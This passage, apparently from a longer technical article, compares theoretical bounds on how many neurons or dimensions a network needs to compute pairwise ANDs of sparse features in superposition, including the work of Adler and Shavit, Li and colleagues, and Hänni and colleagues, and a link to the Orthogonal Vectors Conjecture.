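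An ordinary accuracy score would show almost none of this, because it measures the share of wrong outputs. At the central width with the adjusted bias, 85% of draws contain an error, but only about one output in $10^{21}$ is wrong. Li and colleagues prove that the share of wrong outputs tends to 0 whenever $n$ grows faster than $v$, however many features there are.

### Which readouts the lower bounds cover

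The lower bound for expected errors holds for any readout that sets each unit's weights and bias using only that unit's two directions and random numbers. The rule may differ between units. If $n$ is a fixed percentage below the threshold with the best bias, the expected number of errors still tends to infinity. The proof can consider one unit at a time. Given the unit's two directions, the interference from the other active features is normal with a known variance, whatever the weights. Some kind of pair therefore has too small a margin against this interference, and summing the failure probabilities over all pairs gives the bound.

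The lower bound for reliability covers much less. It applies only to *shared* rules, in which all units use the same two weights for their two directions and the same bias. No shared rule works below $v(3\lambda_1+\lambda_0)^2$, even if it is picked after seeing the readouts. The theorem does not cover units that adapt to their own directions. For example, the directions of features 1 and 2 are never exactly at right angles, and the unit for that pair could have weights that cancel the overlap. Li and colleagues show that this does not help with expected errors, at least to leading order. Whether it could lower the threshold for reliability is an open problem, and no lower bound for such units is known. The proof for expected errors does not provide one, because the expected number of errors can be large even when almost every draw is perfect.

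Both lower bounds also depend on the normal random code. For the coin-flip code and the midpoint bias, Li and colleagues prove that slightly more than $16\,v\ln(vm)$ dimensions are enough to make expected errors vanish, just as for the normal code. They do not know whether the reliability threshold is also the same.

A code designed for the purpose needs far fewer dimensions. Number the features from 1 to $m$ and consider the polynomial

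$$p(y) = \prod_{l\ \text{active}} (y-l)^2.$$

The polynomial $p$ is 0 at the index of every active feature and at least 1 at the index of every other feature. So $p(i) + p(j)$ is below 1/2 exactly when features $i$ and $j$ are both active. The polynomial has $2v$ coefficients besides the leading 1, and $p(i) + p(j)$ is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. If the stored vector consists of these coefficients, one threshold unit per pair computes every AND without error. With ten active features, the vector has 20 coordinates, regardless of the total number of features.

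The example requires very high precision. With a million features, the constant coefficient can be close to $10^{120}$, and the units have to detect a difference of 1. Still, the example shows that the factor $\ln m$ comes from reading a random code and not from the task. Li and colleagues also prove that any code needs order $v$ coordinates if $\ln v$ is much smaller than $\ln m$ and the number of threshold units is at most polynomial in $m$. They leave open whether a code that adds up feature patterns of moderate size could come close to order $v$.

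### Half a trillion threshold units

All these thresholds grow like $\log m$ when $v$ is fixed, while Adler and Shavit's lower bound grows like $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$. The two are compatible because the thresholds measure only the length of the stored vector. The layer that reads it has one threshold unit for each pair of features, or about half a trillion neurons for a million features. As with the universal-AND network, the readout weights can encode any order of the outputs.

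The outputs also stay unpacked in this model. To pass them on in superposition, each unit that outputs 1 could add a random direction of its own to a second vector. With $v$ active inputs, $a = v(v-1)/2$ of the $N = m(m-1)/2$ outputs are then active. Li and colleagues show that with the best bias, the expected number of errors in reading this second vector vanishes above

$$2a\left(\sqrt{\ln(N-a)}+\sqrt{\ln a}\right)^2$$

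dimensions. For the example, with 45 active outputs, that is roughly 4,600 dimensions, about three times the 1,518 that the input vector needs for the same goal. So the packed outputs also fit into a short vector. But between the two vectors there are still half a trillion threshold units, because each AND has to pass its own threshold before it enters the second vector. Adler and Shavit's bound is about networks with square weight matrices, which have no such layer.

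## The cost of more active features

Adler and Shavit's lower bound also applies to networks that must handle more than two active features, since they must also handle inputs with only two. But the bound does not grow with $v$, the number of active features allowed. Counting instances can't make it grow, because allowing more active features adds no new instances, and for an unrestricted procedure $T$ the same parameter string works for every $v$.

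A lower bound that grows with $v$ has to come from something else, such as storage. If each neuron holds one bit, as in Adler and Shavit's networks after the clean-up steps, a layer needs at least about $v \log_2(m/v)$ neurons to keep all active sets distinct. For a million features, this exceeds the computing bound of 1,075 neurons once about 71 features are active. If the readouts must be linear and work on every input, the bound by Garg and colleagues grows almost as fast as $v^2$.

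### A third active feature

Most of Adler and Shavit's construction for two active inputs also works for any constant number of active inputs. The exception is the cutoff neuron, which switches off a group of outputs when two super-heavy inputs (those in more than $\sqrt{m'}$ ANDs) are active. If a light input is also active, its AND with one of the super-heavy inputs may be true, and the cutoff neuron would erase that output.

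To fix this, Adler and Shavit keep the network for two active inputs and run many copies of it. For $v = 3$ the copies come in pairs. For each pair of copies, the designer flips a coin for every input to decide which copy receives it, and each copy computes only the ANDs whose inputs it has both received. If features 1, 2 and 3 are active, there are four equally likely ways to split them:

| One copy receives | The other receives | AND computed, if listed |
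|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | none | none |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 AND 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 AND 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 AND 3 |

In the first case, an extra mechanism detects when a copy has three active inputs and sets all of that copy's outputs to 0. Every other copy has at most two active inputs, so its answers are exact. The network adds the results from all copies and caps each output at 1. No copy produces a false AND, so the result is correct if each active pair is separated from the third feature in at least one copy.

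Adler and Shavit say only that the detector is similar to the cutoff neuron. The detector can't add up the readouts of all inputs in a copy, because hundreds of thousands of small false readings would swamp the count. One design that avoids this, which is not in the paper, adds up the activities of the copy's packed input after clean-up. With 28 neurons per feature, two active features give a total of at most 56, and three give at least 72 as long as no two features share more than four neurons.

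### How many copies

A pair of copies isolates a given active pair with probability $1/2^{v-1}$, because both members must go to the same copy and the other $v-2$ active features must all go to the other. There are $\binom{m}{v}$ possible active sets of size $v$, each with $\binom{v}{2}$ pairs. By the union bound, slightly more than

$$2^{v-1} \ln\left[\binom{m}{v}\binom{v}{2}\right]$$

random splits are enough to isolate every pair in every set. This gives Adler and Shavit's factor of $O(v\,2^v \log m)$. The exponential comes from the small chance of isolating a pair, and $v \log m$ comes from the number of active sets.

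For a million features and $v = 3$, an exact version of this calculation gives 142 splits. Each copy receives half the inputs and about a quarter of the ANDs, so it can be roughly half as wide as the original network for two active features. The total width is then about 142 times that of the original, or about 65,000 times for $v = 10$.

At a million ANDs, multiplying the earlier figure of about 20,000 neurons (without constant factors) by 142 gives 2.8 million, which is more than one neuron per AND and therefore too many for superposition. If there are as many ANDs as features, the construction uses fewer neurons than ANDs only above about 17 million ANDs for $v = 3$ and about 50 trillion for $v = 10$. Adler and Shavit state that the construction can compute in superposition up to $v = O(\log m')$. Their formula implies that $v$ must stay below half of $\log_2 m'$, by a margin that depends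 on the other logarithmic factors.

The exponential may be avoidable. A rough calculation, again not in the paper, suggests that it comes from splitting the inputs only two ways. If each split distributes them among $v-1$ copies, it isolates a given active pair with probability

$$\frac{1}{v-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{v-1}\right)^{v-2} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{e\,(v-1)}.$$

Each copy has about $1/(v-1)^2$ of the ANDs and can be narrower by a factor of about $v-1$, so a split requires no more neurons than before. The total factor becomes $O(v^2 \log m)$. For a million features, these are the widths as multiples of the width for two active features:

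| Active features | Two copies per split | $v-1$ copies per split |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 142 | 142 |
| 5 | 1,030 | 600 |
| 10 | 65,000 | 2,900 |
| 20 | 125 million | 12,000 |

This estimate counts only the copies. The network must also send the packed inputs to all the copies without too much interference. Adler and Shavit consider this easy because the width of their network grows so quickly with $v$, but the narrower design would need a separate proof for this step.

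### ANDs of more than two features

With more active features, the network can also compute ANDs of $k$ features. Adler and Shavit build each one as a tree of pairwise ANDs. For $k = 4$, the first round computes "1 AND 2" and "3 AND 4", and the second combines the results. The depth grows by a factor of $\log k$. The width still grows at the same rate, because the existing copies are enough and each round has half as many ANDs as the one before. Since a $k$-way AND is only true if $k$ features are active, $k$ can't exceed $v$ and is also limited to order $\log m'$.

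A round of ANDs can increase the number of active features, which their sketch does not discuss. Four active inputs can make six pairwise ANDs true if different trees use different pairs, and ten can make 45 true. In a chain of layers, $v$ has to be large enough for the layer with the most active features, which requires many more neurons when the width grows like $2^v$.

### Growth rates that measure different things

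The width of Hänni and colleagues' circuit emulation grows only like $v^2$, but they require every layer of the circuit to have at most $v$ active gates. If the number of active features increases from ten to 45, $v$ must therefore be at least 45 from the start.

For the simpler task of computing all pairwise ANDs from separate inputs, Hänni and colleagues treat $v$ as fixed. Their proof sketch bounds the readout error by a term of order $v^2(\log m)^2/\sqrt n$, which would make the width grow like $v^4$. This bound can be tightened, because the error is at most the number of other active features that the pair's shared neurons read on average. That average is of order $v(\log m)^2/\sqrt n$, so a width proportional to $v^2$ should be enough here too.

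Li and colleagues' thresholds for random codes grow linearly in $v$ apart from logarithmic factors, but those factors matter. For a million features, going from 10 to 100 active features raises the lowest of their four thresholds from 1,368 to about 20,600 dimensions, a 15-fold increase.

| Result | Growth with $v$ | What it counts | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler and Shavit's lower bound | none | neurons per layer | two active features are enough for the proof |
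| Adler and Shavit's copies | $v\,2^v$ | neurons per layer | every input with at most $v$ active |
| Hänni and colleagues' circuits | $v^2$ | neurons per layer | all but a negligible share, with every layer sparse |
| Li and colleagues' thresholds | $v$, apart from logarithms | coordinates of the stored vector | a random active set |

The last row can't be compared with the others, because the layer that reads the vector has a threshold unit for every AND. The linear growth in that row also depends on choosing the active set independently of the code, as it does for plain storage.

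The neuron counts in the second and third rows also depend differently on $m$, and the $\tilde O$ in the circuit theorem hides an unspecified power of $\log m$. With a million features, a million outputs and all constants set to 1, the circuit network is narrower even at $v = 2$ if there is no hidden logarithmic factor. If the hidden factor is $(\log_2 m)^4$, the circuit network is narrower only from about $v = 16$.

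### No limit on active features

Adler and Shavit state that if any number of inputs may be active, a single layer that computes pairwise ANDs with $n = o(m'/\log m')$ neurons would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. Here $n = o(m'/\log m')$ means that $n$ becomes a vanishing fraction of $m'/\log m'$ as $m'$ grows. They credit this result to a personal communication from the complexity theorist Ryan Williams in February 2025 and do not give a proof. Two of Williams's papers contain the tools for one version of the argument.

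The Orthogonal Vectors problem is to decide whether any two of $N$ equal-length lists of zeros and ones have no 1 in the same position. Among 1100, 0110 and 0011, the first and third are such a pair. Checking every pair takes about $N^2$ comparisons, and the conjecture is that no method is much faster unless the lists are very short. *New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) states the conjecture that for every $\epsilon > 0$ there is a constant $c$ such that no algorithm, even a randomised one, solves the problem in time $O(N^{2-\epsilon})$ for lists of length $c \log N$.

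To connect this to ANDs, take two lists $x$ and $y$ of length $m'$ as the $2m'$ inputs of a layer, and let the layer compute the AND of $x_i$ and $y_i$ for every position $i$. The lists are orthogonal exactly when all $m'$ ANDs are 0. Suppose the layer consists of $n$ threshold neurons, which are either on or off, and that their on/off pattern determines every AND. The argument then has three steps:

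1. Williams (2018), in *Limits on representing Boolean functions by linear combinations of simple functions*, uses a theorem by Hansen and Podolskii to replace each threshold neuron with a sum of exact thresholds. An exact threshold is 1 when a weighted sum *equals* a given number. The number of terms is polynomial in $m'$.
2. Each on/off pattern is an AND of $n$ threshold conditions. Multiplying out their sums gives $2^{O(n \log m')}$ terms, and a second theorem by Hansen and Podolskii turns each term into a single exact threshold.
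3. Adding up the patterns that mean "all ANDs are 0" expresses orthogonality as a sum of $2^{O(n\log m')}$ exact thresholds. If $n = o(m'/\log m')$, this number is $2^{o(m')}$.

*The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture and Non-Uniform Circuit Lower Bounds* (Williams, 2024) shows how to turn such a sum into a fast algorithm. An exact threshold on $x$ and $y$ checks whether a number computed from $x$ equals a number computed from $y$. After sorting these numbers, an algorithm can count all matching pairs in little more than $N$ steps. Adding the counts for all terms gives the number of orthogonal pairs. For lists of length $c \log N$, there are only $N^{o(1)}$ terms, so the algorithm takes $N^{1+o(1)}$ steps in total, which refutes the conjecture.

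The algorithm also has to find the sum, which Williams does by searching for a sum for short lists and then cutting long lists into short blocks. Two lists are orthogonal if they are orthogonal in every block, so multiplying the sums for the blocks gives a sum for the whole. He used a computer search to find a sum of five terms for blocks of five positions. Lists of length 20 split into four such blocks, so a million of them need $5^4 = 625$ rounds of sorting and counting instead of half a trillion comparisons.

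### How much the barrier adds

The barrier is conditional on the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, about which opinions differ. The conjecture follows from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard it is to satisfy logical formulas. *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture for Branching Programs and Formulas* (Kane and Williams, 2017) proves it for restricted kinds of computation. But Williams expresses some scepticism in his 2024 paper. In his searches, lists of up to six positions never needed more terms than positions, and the conjecture is false if the number of terms stays subexponential for longer lists.

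The version of the argument given here works without the conjecture. With no limit on active features, the ANDs of $m'$ separate pairs can take $2^{m'}$ combinations of values, while $n$ neurons that are on or off have only $2^n$ patterns, so $n$ must be at least $m'$. The same bound holds for any activation function if the readout for each AND compares its own weighted sum of the neurons with a threshold, because $m'$ thresholds divide $n$-dimensional space into fewer than $2^{m'}$ regions when $n$ is less than $m'$. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three ANDs have eight combinations of values. A layer therefore can't hold these ANDs in superposition and still allow such readouts.

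The pairs have to be separate. If the list contains every pair of $m$ features, a threshold can read any AND from $m$ neurons that copy the inputs, and $m$ is far below $m'/\log m'$. This design does not refute the published claim, which must therefore refer to sparser lists or stricter readouts.

An algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors only needs to know whether *any* AND is true, not the value of each one. Even this weaker requirement gives an unconditional lower bound for threshold neurons. Suppose two people hold one list each. By a 1992 theorem of Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger, which Williams cites, they must exchange $\Omega(m')$ bits to find out whether the lists both have a 1 in the same position, even if they may sometimes be wrong. They can evaluate a threshold neuron with $O(\log m')$ bits, so a layer of them that computes this needs $\Omega(m'/\log m')$ neurons. The conjecture could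 still matter for other kinds of layer. For sums of ReLU neurons, Williams can derive a fast algorithm only if the weights are easy to compute.

This is consistent with Adler and Shavit's construction for sparse inputs. If each list of length $c\log N$ contains at most $v$ ones, with $v$ fixed, there are at most $(1 + c \log N)^v$ different lists. An algorithm can remove the duplicates and compare the few that remain.
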